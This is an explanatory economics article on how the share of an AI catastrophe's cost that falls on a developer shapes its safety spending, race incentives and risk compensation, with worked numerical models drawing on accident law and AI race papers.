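# How a developer's share of catastrophe costs changes the payoff from cheaper AI safety

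## What does it mean for a developer to bear a share of a catastrophe's cost?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can lower the chance that their systems cause a catastrophe, but the precautions take money and time and sometimes reduce performance. A company that chooses its own level of precaution has reason to weigh these drawbacks against its own expected losses from a catastrophe. A serious AI catastrophe would probably also hurt competitors, customers and bystanders, and conceivably everyone alive. The responsible company's share of the total harm therefore affects how careful it is, and also what changes when somebody finds a cheaper way to be careful.

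### Private risk and social risk

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Pollution is the usual example. A polluter considers its direct costs and profit opportunities but ignores the health care costs and lost tourism it causes, so it produces too much (Helbling 2017, *Externalities*). *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield 2019) applies the idea to AI companies, using Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault as an illustration. Bad brakes endanger the people who bought the car, and buyers who know about the danger will pay less or go elsewhere, so some of that harm comes back to the manufacturer. Bad brakes also endanger pedestrians, who aren't customers. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm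 to non-customers, because that harm costs the companies too little.

Let D be the cost of a catastrophe to everyone, including the developer that caused it, and let α, the developer's share, be the fraction of D that falls on that developer. If the catastrophe has probability p, the developer's expected loss, or private risk, is p × αD. The expected loss to everyone, or social risk, is p × D. The expected externality is the social risk minus the private risk.

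Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's next system has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and that the developer would bear $2 billion of this, a 2% share, through lost business and compensation. The expected harm is $1 billion for society as a whole (the social risk), of which $20 million falls on the developer (the private risk). A safety programme that halves the probability of catastrophe would reduce the social risk by $500 million but the private risk by only $10 million. If the programme costs $50 million, the developer declines it, even though society would gain far more than that. If a new technique cuts the cost to $8 million, the developer buys the programme, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 0.5%.

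A developer that would bear the whole $100 billion buys the programme even at the original price, so the new technique saves it $42 million but doesn't change the probability of a catastrophe. A developer with a 1% share wouldn't buy it at either price, because the programme is worth only $5 million to it. In this example, the price cut changes the decision only for shares between 1.6% and 10%. The all-or-nothing purchase exaggerates the jumps, since a developer can usually do a little more or a little less safety work. But the example still shows that a developer with a low share leaves cheap risk reduction undone and responds less when the price falls.

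A developer's safety effort, x, is how much it does to lower the probability of catastrophe, and each unit of effort has a cost, c. Askell and colleagues list testing, data curation and research, along with costs that don't appear in a budget: the advantage a company loses if a rival reaches the market first, the revenue from products it decides not to build, and the performance it gives up, as when a maker of self-driving cars caps their speed. Cheaper safety can mean that c falls, or that a technique reduces risk more for the same spending. The distinction matters for an input such as computing power, which developers use to make systems both safer and stronger, because a lower price makes both activities cheaper.

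Lost customers, damaged reputations, lawsuits and regulation all make a company bear some of the harm it causes, so the developer's share, α, depends on how strong these pressures are. Askell and colleagues think they are weaker in AI than in most industries, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. The classic remedy, which Helbling credits to the economist Arthur Pigou, is a tax equal to the harm done to others, so that the developer faces the full social cost. People who run and staff AI companies also care what happens to strangers, and their concern influences decisions much as a larger share would. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit as a kind of worst case, and say they do not find this assumption plausible.

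### Who gets hurt

The developer's share depends heavily on whom the catastrophe reaches, and three patterns cover most of the ground.

A catastrophe may harm only the developer that caused it, as when an AI system wrecks the developer's own infrastructure. In that case α is 1, private risk equals social risk, and the harm creates no externality.

A catastrophe may harm all competing developers. For example, an accident at one laboratory could lead governments to ban the technology, and every company in the business would lose its investment. If n equally placed developers suffer equally and nobody else loses anything, each developer's share of the cost, α, is 1/n, which is a half with two developers and a fifth with five.

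A catastrophe may instead harm the whole world, in which case the developer's share of the cost, α, is close to zero. Actual accidents would often mix these patterns. For example, a ban that ruined the industry would presumably follow an event that had already hurt some members of the public.

A developer's share of a catastrophe's cost is different from the size of its own loss. In an extinction, the developer loses the company, its future profits, and the lives of its owners and staff, so no fine could add to its loss. Yet its share is tiny. If each life is valued at $10 million, purely for the arithmetic, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80,000 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion with 5,000 employees loses about $1.05 trillion, or one part in 76,000 of the total. In an accident that costs the developer $2 billion and harms nobody else, its share is 100%, but its loss is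 about five hundred times smaller. If the two dangers were equally likely, a wholly selfish developer with no rivals would work far harder to prevent the extinction. It would still do much too little by anyone else's standard, since it would refuse to spend a dollar to remove $70,000 of expected harm from extinction.

So αD, the size of the private loss, determines how strongly a lone developer wants to avoid a catastrophe, and α determines how far that desire falls short of everyone's combined. A larger private loss may not deter a developer that has rivals. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. A failure by either imposes the same loss on both, so each player's share of their joint loss is a half. A player that goes first faces the chance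 of catastrophe, but a player that waits faces the same chance because its rival goes first. The loss therefore cancels when a player compares the two options. Tan concludes that a bigger shared catastrophe does not deter either player, and even widens what he calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy although the expected value is negative after allowing for risk.

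The argument assumes that each player expects the other to advance regardless, which not everyone accepts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries competing for superintelligence. In its model, loss of control also harms both the developer and its rival, but the harm can exceed the value of a safe win and outweigh the appeal of a risky one. So whether a large private loss restrains a racing developer depends on the race as well as the loss.

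### What published race models assume

Much of the later work on AI races builds on *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level x between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability x and ends in disaster with probability 1 − x.

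Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster gives every team 0, whoever caused it. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Teams do not mind who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means that a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

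The key outcome in such a model is the equilibrium risk, the probability of catastrophe once every developer has made its best choice given the others' choices. Suppose n teams each choose safety level x, the probability that the winner avoids catastrophe, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If the enmity between teams is e, winning is worth xe more than losing. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, for an expected gain of εxe/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the reduction adds ε to the chance of catastrophe, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at x = μ/(en), so the equilibrium risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ/(en) exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60%.

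Enmity also determines how the teams divide the damage. In a disaster, the winner loses the 1 it would have had, and each other team loses the 1 − e it would have had. The winner's share of the teams' joint loss is thus 1/(1 + (n − 1)(1 − e)). This share is 1/n at zero enmity and 1 at full enmity, where the other teams would have had nothing even without a disaster. But the risk of disaster is also highest at full enmity. The winner bears all of the harm that the model counts and still cuts corners, because enmity is also the value of beating the others. In a contest, where a developer's chance of the prize depends on its speed or performance relative to rivals, a high share does not guarantee much caution.

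Bova and colleagues note in a footnote that Armstrong and colleagues had an existential disaster in mind, but that a payoff of zero for every team would equally describe a disaster that led to a complete ban on the technology. The teams would behave identically in either case, even though the developer's share of the total harm, D, could differ by a factor of thousands.

Other modellers have divided the loss differently. In *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), only the developer that ignored precautions loses its gains after a setback, though a supplementary version spreads part of the damage to its competitor. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), every player bears its own disaster cost and nobody receives the prize. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys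 every laboratory's stake. Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) that disaster permanently ends the profits of both competing firms, and in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) they interpret the event as the extinction of the industry.

| Model | Who loses in a catastrophe | Responsible developer's share of the racers' joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team gets zero | From 1/n to 1, rising with enmity |
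| Han and colleagues, main version | Only the developer that skipped precautions | 1 |
| Jensen and colleagues | Everyone: no prize, and each player pays its own disaster cost | Varies with those costs; 1/n for identical players before anyone has won |
| Tan | Both players, equally | 1/2 |
| Gan | Every laboratory loses its stake | 1/n for identical laboratories |
| Fudenberg and Koh, both papers | Both firms lose all future profits | 1/2 when the firms are level |

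The last column measures shares of the racers' joint loss because none of these models includes a payoff for anyone outside the race. If a catastrophe reached the public, most of the entries would be far smaller as shares of D. Gan states that his benchmark of coordinated laboratories is not a social optimum, since it excludes losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. Fudenberg and Koh remark in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they took social losses into account. In this literature, a "shared" catastrophe is normally one that competitors share with one another.

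### Measuring what cheaper safety achieves

We can reasonably measure the payoff from cheaper safety in three ways: the fall in the probability of catastrophe, the fall in expected harm (p × D), and the rise in total welfare after all costs and benefits are counted. These measures can give different answers, even in the invented example above. For the developer with a 2% share, the new technique cuts the probability by half a percentage point and expected harm by $500 million, and it adds $492 million to welfare after the developer has paid for the programme. For the developer that bears the full cost of a catastrophe, the technique changes neither the probability nor the expected harm, but welfare still rises by $42 million because the same protection now takes fewer resources.

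Expected harm can rise if D, the damage a catastrophe would do, increases, even as catastrophe becomes less likely. A developer might respond to better safety techniques by building a more powerful system. If the chance of catastrophe fell from 1% to 0.8% while the damage rose from $100 billion to $150 billion, expected harm would rise by 20%.

Taking more risk can even raise welfare. Han and colleagues identify an "innovation zone" in which the chance of a setback is low enough, relative to the speed gained by skipping precautions, that developers do better on average when all of them do so. Their welfare figure averages over the developers only, so it would need correcting for any harm to the public. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, welfare and safety cannot conflict in this way if enmity and the number of teams stay fixed. The payoff formula in Bova and colleagues shows that a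 team's expected payoff is then proportional to expected safety, because precautions set a team back in the race but use up no resources. Jensen and colleagues do charge their players for computing power, but they judge policies by the probability that no disaster occurs, so a policy that made disaster slightly less likely at enormous expense would count as a success.

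## Why can cheaper safety help more when the developer bears less of the harm?

Cheaper safety often helps society more when the developer would bear less of a catastrophe's cost. A developer that would bear a tenth of the cost does less safety work than one that would bear all of it, so it leaves more risk in place, and cheaper safety gives it a reason to remove some of that risk. The simplest case is a single developer with no rivals that has already decided what to build and chooses only how much safety effort to make. Holding the product fixed rules out, for now, the possibility that the developer responds to cheaper safety by building something more powerful.

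### The unilateral accident model

Economists who study accident law have a standard tool for this kind of problem, the unilateral accident model. In this model, one party can cause harm and others suffer it. *Unilateral Accident Model* (Chandler, 2011) describes the victims as unable to change the probability of an accident. The model fits road accidents only roughly, since pedestrians can look before they cross. It probably fits an AI catastrophe better, because most of the people at risk could do little to prevent it.

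In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) analysed an injurer who chooses a level of care. More care lowers expected accident losses, with diminishing returns. Everyone in the model is risk neutral, meaning they care only about average gains and losses. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its costs then match society's, so it takes the right amount of care. With no liability, it takes no care. In a later survey, *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) expressed the care decision as choosing x to minimise x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm. Shavell credits the basic results about care to Brown's 1973 work.

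The developer's share, α, is 1 under strict liability with full payment, and 0 with no liability and no other private loss. Most AI developers presumably fall somewhere between. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied one reason for this, which is that nobody can lose more than they own. An injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, so its share is 0.3. Shavell proved that under strict liability such injurers take no care if their assets are low enough, and above that level take more care the more they own.

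Limited assets are only one reason a developer may bear a small share of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, which give private companies less reason to invest in safety even when they could afford to pay for the damage.

### How much safety the developer buys

Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if the developer makes no safety effort, and suppose that each unit of effort removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. After x units, the probability is

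p = p₀ · exp(−kx)

where exp(−kx) means 2.718 raised to the power −kx, and k measures how well effort works. With k = 1, a unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so a 10% risk falls to 3.7% after one unit, 1.4% after two and 0.5% after three. A series of independent checks would behave like this if each one caught a constant fraction of the faults that had slipped past the others.

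The developer pays c for each unit of effort and expects to lose αD with probability p. It therefore chooses x to minimise

cx + α · p₀ · exp(−kx) · D.

Consider a small addition to its effort. The addition costs c per unit. It lowers the probability of catastrophe by kp per unit, since an exponential curve falls at a rate proportional to its own height, and this is worth αkpD to the developer. The developer keeps adding effort while αkpD is greater than c. But p falls as effort rises, so each addition is worth less than the last, and the developer stops when the two are equal:

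αkpD = c, and therefore p = c/(αkD).

This is the equilibrium risk, which with only one developer is simply the risk it chooses to leave. Setting p₀ · exp(−kx) equal to c/(αkD) and taking logarithms gives the effort behind it:

x = (1/k) · ln(αkp₀D/c).

The formulas hold only while c, the price of effort, is below αkp₀D, the value to the developer of the first bit of effort. Effort is worth most at the start, when the risk is highest, so if c is above αkp₀D, the developer makes no effort and the risk stays at p₀. This case corresponds to Shavell's injurers who own too little to bother with care.

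The starting risk p₀ doesn't appear in the formula for equilibrium risk, so a product that begins with a 20% chance of catastrophe ends up at the same risk as one that begins at 10%, after somewhat more effort. The expected harm, pD, is c/(αk), which doesn't depend on the size of the catastrophe, D. If D grows tenfold and the developer's share, α, stays the same, the developer makes the catastrophe ten times less likely. In practice the share probably wouldn't stay the same. A developer that can lose only what it owns has a fixed private loss, αD, so it reduces the risk to the same probability whatever the size of the catastrophe, and expected harm grows in proportion to D.

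### What society gains when the price falls

Society's total cost is the developer's spending on safety plus the expected harm to everyone, or cx + pD. Suppose that c falls slightly while the developer is making some effort. For each unit by which c falls:

- The developer saves x on the effort it was already making.
- It adds 1/(kc) units of effort, which cost it c each, or 1/k in total.
- The extra effort lowers expected harm by 1/(αk).

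Adding the savings and subtracting the extra spending gives society's gain:

x − 1/k + 1/(αk) = x + (1 − α)/(αk).

The x is money saved. The remainder, (1 − α)/(αk), is harm avoided that the developer had ignored. The extra effort only just pays for itself from the developer's point of view, because the developer stops where a little more effort costs as much as it saves. So the developer's part of the avoided harm cancels against the cost of the effort, and everyone else's part is pure gain. (The developer itself gains only x, which affects what it would pay for cheaper safety.)

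When α = 1, the developer ignores none of the harm, so a price cut is worth only the money it saves. As α falls, the developer makes less effort, so a cut saves less money, but the ignored harm grows faster than the savings shrink. If α falls by 1% of its value, the savings term x drops by about 0.01/k, while the ignored-harm term (1 − α)/(αk) rises by about 0.01/(αk), which is larger for any share below 1. Society's gain from a small price cut therefore keeps rising as the developer's share falls, until the share reaches c/(kp₀D). Below that share, the developer makes no effort, so a small cut saves no money and removes no risk, and the gain drops abruptly from its highest value to zero.

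### A worked example

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion, that its probability without any safety effort is 10%, and that k = 1. A new technique then cuts the cost of a unit of effort from $2 billion to $1 billion.

| Developer's share (α) | Safety effort, in units | Safety spending | Probability of catastrophe | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 → 4.6 | $7.8bn → $4.6bn | 0.2% → 0.1% | $4.2bn |
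| 0.1 | 1.6 → 2.3 | $3.2bn → $2.3bn | 2% → 1% | $10.9bn |
| 0.02 | 0 → 0.7 | $0 → $0.7bn | 10% → 5% | $49.3bn |
| 0.005 | 0 → 0 | $0 → $0 | 10% → 10% | $0 |

When the developer bears all of the harm, most of the $4.2 billion gain comes from its safety budget, which falls by $3.2 billion even as the risk halves. When it bears 10%, the budget falls by only $0.9 billion, but expected harm falls by $10 billion. When it bears 2%, the old price of safety was just high enough that it spent nothing. With the cheaper technique it spends $0.7 billion, and expected harm falls by $50 billion.

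If the developer bears a 0.005 share of the harm, the first bit of safety effort is worth $0.5 billion per unit to the developer and $100 billion per unit to society. At a price of $1 billion per unit, the developer still makes no effort. It would start only if the price fell below $0.5 billion, and a price of $0.25 billion would bring its risk down to 5%.

**Halving c halves the probability of catastrophe in each of the first three rows.** This is because equilibrium risk is c/(αkD) at any share above the zero-effort region. Each of these developers adds the same 0.7 units of effort. The developer with a share of 0.1 is no more responsive to the price than the one that bears all the harm, but it starts with ten times the risk, so halving that risk removes ten times as much. A regulator that judged a technique by its percentage reduction in risk would rate it equally useful in all three cases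 and miss the larger absolute reduction at smaller shares.

A large gain from cheaper safety is also a sign that society's costs were high before. When the developer's share of the harm is 0.1, society's total cost is $12.3 billion even after the price of safety is halved. If the developer bore all the harm, the total would be $9.8 billion at the old price. Raising the share from 0.1 to 1 without any new technique would save society $13.4 billion, more than the $10.9 billion saved by halving the price.

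In this model, a technique that doubles k, so that each unit of effort works twice as well, has the same effect as one that halves c, because both the risk and the developer's spending depend only on the ratio of c to k. The effects can differ under other assumptions, for instance if a better technique also removes dangers that no amount of the old effort could reduce.

### Could real developers be in the zero-effort region?

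The numbers in the example are illustrative, and k is the one nobody knows even roughly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the same exponential curve for the risk of human extinction from AI, but adds a portion of the risk that no spending can remove. He asks how much society as a whole should spend, counting only the lives of people now alive. His baseline assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that half of it is removable, and that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of GDP each year, because a standard valuation puts an American's remaining life at about 180 times annual consumption per person.

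Jones also finds cases in which society should spend nothing, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. In the one-developer model, zero effort is the right choice for everyone if c exceeds kp₀D. It is a failure when c is between αkp₀D and kp₀D, because effort is then worth its cost for society but not for the developer. If the developer's share α is 0.005, the top of that range is two hundred times the bottom.

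Under Jones's assumptions about effectiveness, any private company would be well inside this range. If spending a year's GDP removes only half of the removable risk, the first dollar pays for itself only when the spender's expected loss from that risk exceeds about 1.4 years of GDP. At 99%, the highest value Jones tries, the threshold is still about a fifth of a year's GDP. Because an expected loss is already multiplied by a small probability, the loss itself would have to be dozens of years of GDP, far more than any company has to lose.

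Yet AI companies do spend money on safety, perhaps partly because they care about more than their own losses and partly because ordinary accidents drive away customers. The curve is also probably wrong for small budgets. Jones chose it to study spending on the scale of a national economy, and a single exponential covering that range makes the first billion dollars almost useless, even though that money may well pay for the easiest improvements.

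The gain from cheaper safety also depends on how much of the risk can be removed. Suppose half of the 10% risk in the worked example could not be removed at any price. The price cut would then be worth $3.5 billion at a share of 1 and $10.2 billion at a share of 0.1, not much less than before. But at a share of 0.02 the gain would fall from $49.3 billion to nothing, because the developer would no longer buy safety effort even at the lower price. Total risk would also no longer fall by the same percentage at every share. It would fall from 5.2% to 5.1% at a share of 1, and from 7% to 6% at a share of 0.1.

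### When effort reduces risk in other ways

An alternative to the exponential curve is a power law, p = A · x^(−η), where A is the risk that remains after one unit of effort and η sets how quickly further effort reduces it. With η = 1, doubling the effort halves the risk. The developer's best effort is then

x = (αηAD/c)^(1/(1+η)),

which is above zero for any positive share, however small. The zero-effort region has disappeared. This happens because the curve is infinitely steep near zero effort, so the first scrap of precaution is always worth buying.

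With η = 1, A = 1% and the other numbers from the worked example unchanged, halving the price now lowers the probability of catastrophe by 29%, whatever share of the harm the developer bears. Society gains $2.6 billion at a share of 1, $4.6 billion at 0.1, $9.4 billion at 0.02 and $18.6 billion at 0.005. The gain keeps growing as the share shrinks, with no sudden drop at the smallest shares.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a power law of this kind for companies that buy access to a language model and then train it further for safety. The cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety training data, in line with scaling laws, the relationships researchers have found between a model's errors and the amount of data used to train it. Each company wants a certain total amount of safety data, and that total rises when data gets cheaper. The model's provider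 has already done some safety training, so the company adds only the difference between that total and the amount of data the provider's training is worth to it. If the provider's training is worth at least the total, the company adds nothing.

The zero-effort region comes back once the developer starts from some existing level of safety. Some starting level is all but necessary, because in the numerical case just described, a pure power law puts the probability of catastrophe above 100% when effort is below 0.01 units. Adding enough existing safety to put the starting risk at 10% restores the region, but only for shares below 0.2% at the old price, compared with 2% under the exponential curve. Whether a developer with a share of 0.5% responds to cheaper safety therefore depends on how much the first efforts reduce risk, which differs between the two curves even though they start from the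 same risk.

Tsoy concludes that subsidising the companies raises total safety if they already invest in it, but that if they invest nothing, the subsidy should go to the provider instead. Cheaper data for the companies can also lead the provider to do less, though combined safety does not fall. Tsoy covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks, so the scaling-law evidence for a power law doesn't necessarily apply to catastrophes.

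Some precautions may achieve nothing until they are nearly complete. A containment system with one open door might be an example. The developer then faces a yes-or-no decision, like the earlier one over the $50 million safety programme. The usual test for society is whether the precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents (Shavell 2000, *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*). The developer applies the same test but counts only its own share of the harm. Suppose anything less than three units of effort leaves the risk at 10%, and three units cut it to 0.5%, which prevents $95 billion of expected harm. At $2 billion a unit, the developer buys the precaution if its share is at least 6.3%. At $1 billion a unit, the cutoff is 3.2%.

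Halving the price is therefore worth $92 billion at a share of 5%, only the $3 billion saved at 10% or 100%, and nothing at 2%. A 10% price cut would change the decision only for shares between 5.7% and 6.3%, so several modest price cuts could have no effect on risk, and the next could then appear to cause the entire reduction.

### A case where the claim fails

On all the curves so far, removing another percentage point of risk costs more as risk falls, and the percentage increase in that cost gets larger. Under the exponential curve, the cost is inversely proportional to the remaining risk, so it rises by about 11% as risk falls from 10% to 9% but doubles as risk falls from 2% to 1%. The power law follows the same pattern. With this pattern, a small cut in the price of safety benefits society more when the developer bears a smaller share of the harm. If the percentage increases got smaller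 as risk fell, the benefit would shrink with the developer's share.

In an example of the second pattern, each unit of effort removes half a percentage point of risk, however much risk remains, and x units cost cx²/2, so each unit costs more than the last. The developer does the easy things first, and the first of them cost almost nothing. The level of effort that is best for the developer is now proportional to its share of the harm. With the same $1,000 billion catastrophe and 10% starting risk, halving c from $2 billion to $1 billion lowers the risk from 8.75% to 7.5% if the developer bears all the harm, and society gains $6.3 billion. If the developer bears a tenth, the risk falls from 9.875% to 9.75%, and society gains $1.2 billion. The developer doubles its effort in both cases, but with the lower share it starts from much less effort, so the risk falls by less.

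It isn't obvious which pattern describes AI safety. Layers of independent checks suggest the accelerating pattern, as does the common experience that the last few faults in a complex system are the hardest to find. But if a developer faces many unrelated hazards, each with a fix that costs a different amount, any pattern is possible.

Research in environmental economics has reached a similarly mixed conclusion. Fischer (2004), in *Emissions Pricing, Spillovers, and Public Investment in Environmentally Friendly Technologies*, examined the value of public research on cleaner technology when polluters pay less than the full cost of their pollution. The return may be higher than under full pricing, because each additional reduction in pollution benefits society more than it saves the polluter. It may also be lower, because polluters have too little incentive to use the technology fully.

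In Fischer's model, strong public support for innovation is justified only if at least a moderate emissions policy is in place and one firm's research significantly benefits others. The one-developer model has no research costs or benefits to other firms, so it cannot reproduce the second condition. Under the exponential curve, the rough equivalent of the first is a policy that raises the developer's share of the harm above c/(kp₀D). In the worked example, this threshold was 2% at the old price and 1% at the new one.

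## What if the developer uses cheaper safety to build a more powerful system?

When the product is fixed, cheaper safety often does more good if the developer bears little of the harm from a catastrophe. But such a developer also gives little weight to the risk it adds if a better safety technique lets it build a more powerful system. Most of that added risk falls on other people, so the technique may do more harm than good.

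Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risk because an activity has become safer. This may already be happening in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes AI systems more reliable. Philip Trammell suggests in *Notes on risk compensation* that this training may also make some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would.

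### A developer that chooses how much power to build

Suppose a developer with no rivals chooses its system's performance, q. A catastrophe has probability q/A, where A now stands for the quality of safety technology rather than the constant in the power law. Doubling A halves the risk of any given system, or lets the developer build one twice as powerful at the same risk. The developer spends nothing on safety in this model, so "cheaper safety" here means better safety technology (a higher A).

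If all goes well, the developer earns v for each unit of performance. In a catastrophe it earns nothing and loses αD. Its expected payoff is

vq(1 − q/A) − αD·q/A.

A little more performance brings in v(1 − q/A) per unit, since the developer collects the money only if there is no catastrophe. It also raises the risk by 1/A per unit, which puts both the existing revenue, vq, and the private loss, αD, at stake. The developer stops where the gain and the cost are equal:

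q = A/2 − αD/(2v), and therefore risk = 1/2 − αD/(2vA).

The term subtracted from 1/2 shrinks as A grows. So once the developer is building anything, better safety technology raises the probability of catastrophe, provided the developer has something of its own to lose. This is because the private loss stays the same while the potential revenue grows, so the loss deters the developer less.

For example, suppose v is $1 billion, a catastrophe costs $22 billion, and the developer bears 1/11 of that, or $2 billion. When A is 4, the developer builds a system with a performance of 1 and a 25% risk of catastrophe. If A doubles to 8, the developer triples performance to 3, and the risk rises to 37.5%. Social value, the developer's expected revenue minus the expected harm to everyone, falls from −$4.75 billion to −$6.375 billion.

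Trammell's model of a single laboratory has the same structure. The laboratory's payoff depends on its system's capability and on a constant that measures how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. In the example, that constant is the private loss, αD, measured in units of performance. Trammell finds that extra safety work leads the laboratory to choose a higher risk when the constant is positive and the same risk when it is zero. He compares safety work to a farming technique that makes carrots cheaper. People respond by buying more carrots, and the laboratory responds by choosing more capability.

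### Why a full share protects society

A developer that bears the whole $22 billion builds nothing until A exceeds 22. Building becomes worthwhile for society at the same point, because the developer's payoff equals society's. If A reaches 44, the developer builds a system with a performance of 11 and accepts a 25% risk of catastrophe. Better safety technology has raised that risk from zero, but society is $2.75 billion better off.

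When safety technology improves, the developer could leave its product unchanged and gain from the lower risk. It builds a more powerful system only if that raises its payoff further. At a share of 1, its payoff includes all the harm, so welfare cannot fall even if the risk rises. Economists call this reasoning an envelope argument.

At a lower share, this protection applies only to the developer's own payoff. Society's welfare is that payoff minus the expected harm to everyone else, which is (1 − α)D times the risk. In the example with a share of 1/11, doubling A raises the developer's payoff from $0.25 billion to $1.125 billion, but it also raises expected harm to others from $5 billion to $7.5 billion.

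When A is 4, a small increase in A would benefit society at a rate of $1.44 billion per unit if performance stayed the same. But the developer adds half a unit of performance for each unit of A. The developer's own gains and losses from this cancel out, because it had already chosen the performance level that was best for itself. Other people lose $2.5 billion per unit of A, so society as a whole loses $1.06 billion per unit.

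The loss does not continue forever. Social value in this model is

(vA − αD)(vA + αD − 2D)/(4vA)

once the developer builds anything. At a share of 1/11 it keeps falling until A is about 9.2, then recovers, and becomes positive only when A exceeds 42. A society that improves its safety technology a little may therefore do worse than one that leaves it alone, and very large improvements would still pay.

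Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, study a related problem with many players, each affected by the average behaviour of the others. They find that a mandatory safety technology can raise or lower welfare, depending on whether the players' actions help or hurt one another and whether the technology makes each player want to do more. AI development has the unfavourable combination, because a developer's extra performance hurts others and better safety technology makes the developer want more of it.

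The example counts only the developer's revenue as a benefit, but powerful systems may be worth much more than that to customers and to science. The developer collects $1 billion for each unit of performance. If the total benefit per unit exceeded about $2.4 billion, doubling A would raise social value despite the extra risk. The system would still do more harm than good unless the benefit per unit exceeded $4.4 billion.

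Even a full share of catastrophe costs protects society only if the developer judges the risk correctly. Trammell considers a laboratory that always believes the risk is as low as it would be if others had done twice as much safety work. If a developer with a full share makes this mistake when A is 11, it thinks A is 22 and builds nothing. When A rises to 22, the developer thinks A is 44, builds a system with a performance of 11 and expects a 25% risk. The true risk is 50%, and society loses $5.5 billion.

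### Crossing the developer's own threshold

Often a developer is only deciding whether to release a system that already exists. Suppose the system has a performance of 1 and the payoffs are the same as before. A developer that would lose $2 billion in a catastrophe releases the system if the risk is below 33.3%, while one that bore all the harm would release it only if the risk were below 4.3%.

Now suppose safety researchers reduce the system's risk from 40% to 30%. At 40%, the developer would not have released the system, so the actual chance of catastrophe would have been zero. At 30%, the developer releases it, and society's expected loss is $5.9 billion. If the researchers got the risk down to 4%, the release would do slightly more good than harm. Their work could therefore leave society worse off if it lowers the risk enough for the developer to release the system, but not enough for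 the release to benefit society.

When the developer's share is 1, its risk threshold for release is the same as society's, so safety work can't trigger a harmful release. At a share of zero, the developer releases any system with a risk below 100%. Safety work then doesn't affect the decision to release, and every reduction in risk is useful. Safety work can trigger a harmful release when the share is between these extremes, because the developer cares enough about its own losses to hold a system back, but not for as long as society would want.

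A developer's share of the costs can also differ between kinds of failure. If a household robot sometimes scalds its owner, its maker bears much of the cost because nobody will buy it. Safety work that stops the scalding could let the maker sell the robot while it still has a rarer and far more destructive fault. If catastrophic failures are much harder to prevent than ordinary ones, early safety research might greatly increase sales while doing very little to prevent catastrophe. This argument is weaker when a rival would release a similar system anyway, because the research then doesn't cause an additional release.

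### When performance has a ceiling

Now suppose that, unlike before, no one can yet build a system with a performance above 1. The developer with a share of 1/11 was already at that level when A was 4. When A doubles, it can't use the extra safety to build a more powerful system, so risk falls from 25% to 12.5%, and social value rises from −$4.75 billion to −$1.875 billion.

The table gives the effect of doubling A from 4 to 8 for four developers, first without a ceiling and then with one.

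| Developer's share (α) | Risk, no ceiling | Change in social value | Risk, performance at most 1 | Change in social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% → 50% | +$1.0bn | 25% → 12.5% | +$2.9bn |
| 1/11 | 25% → 37.5% | −$1.6bn | 25% → 12.5% | +$2.9bn |
| 2/11 | 0% → 25% | −$4.0bn | 0% → 12.5% | −$1.9bn |
| 1 | 0% → 0% | $0 | 0% → 0% | $0 |

With the ceiling, the two developers with the lowest shares deliver the whole safety gain. The developer with a share of 2/11 causes a loss either way, because better technology persuades it to start building. (For the developer at 1/11, raising its share to 1 under the old technology would be worth $4.75 billion to society, more than the $2.9 billion gained from better technology with the ceiling in place.)

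Trammell illustrates the ceiling with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight, since reckless flying offers passengers little beyond a slightly cheaper ticket. He adds that a completely hard ceiling is unrealistic. Developers near the ceiling can usually still push performance a little further, which would offset a small part of the safety gain.

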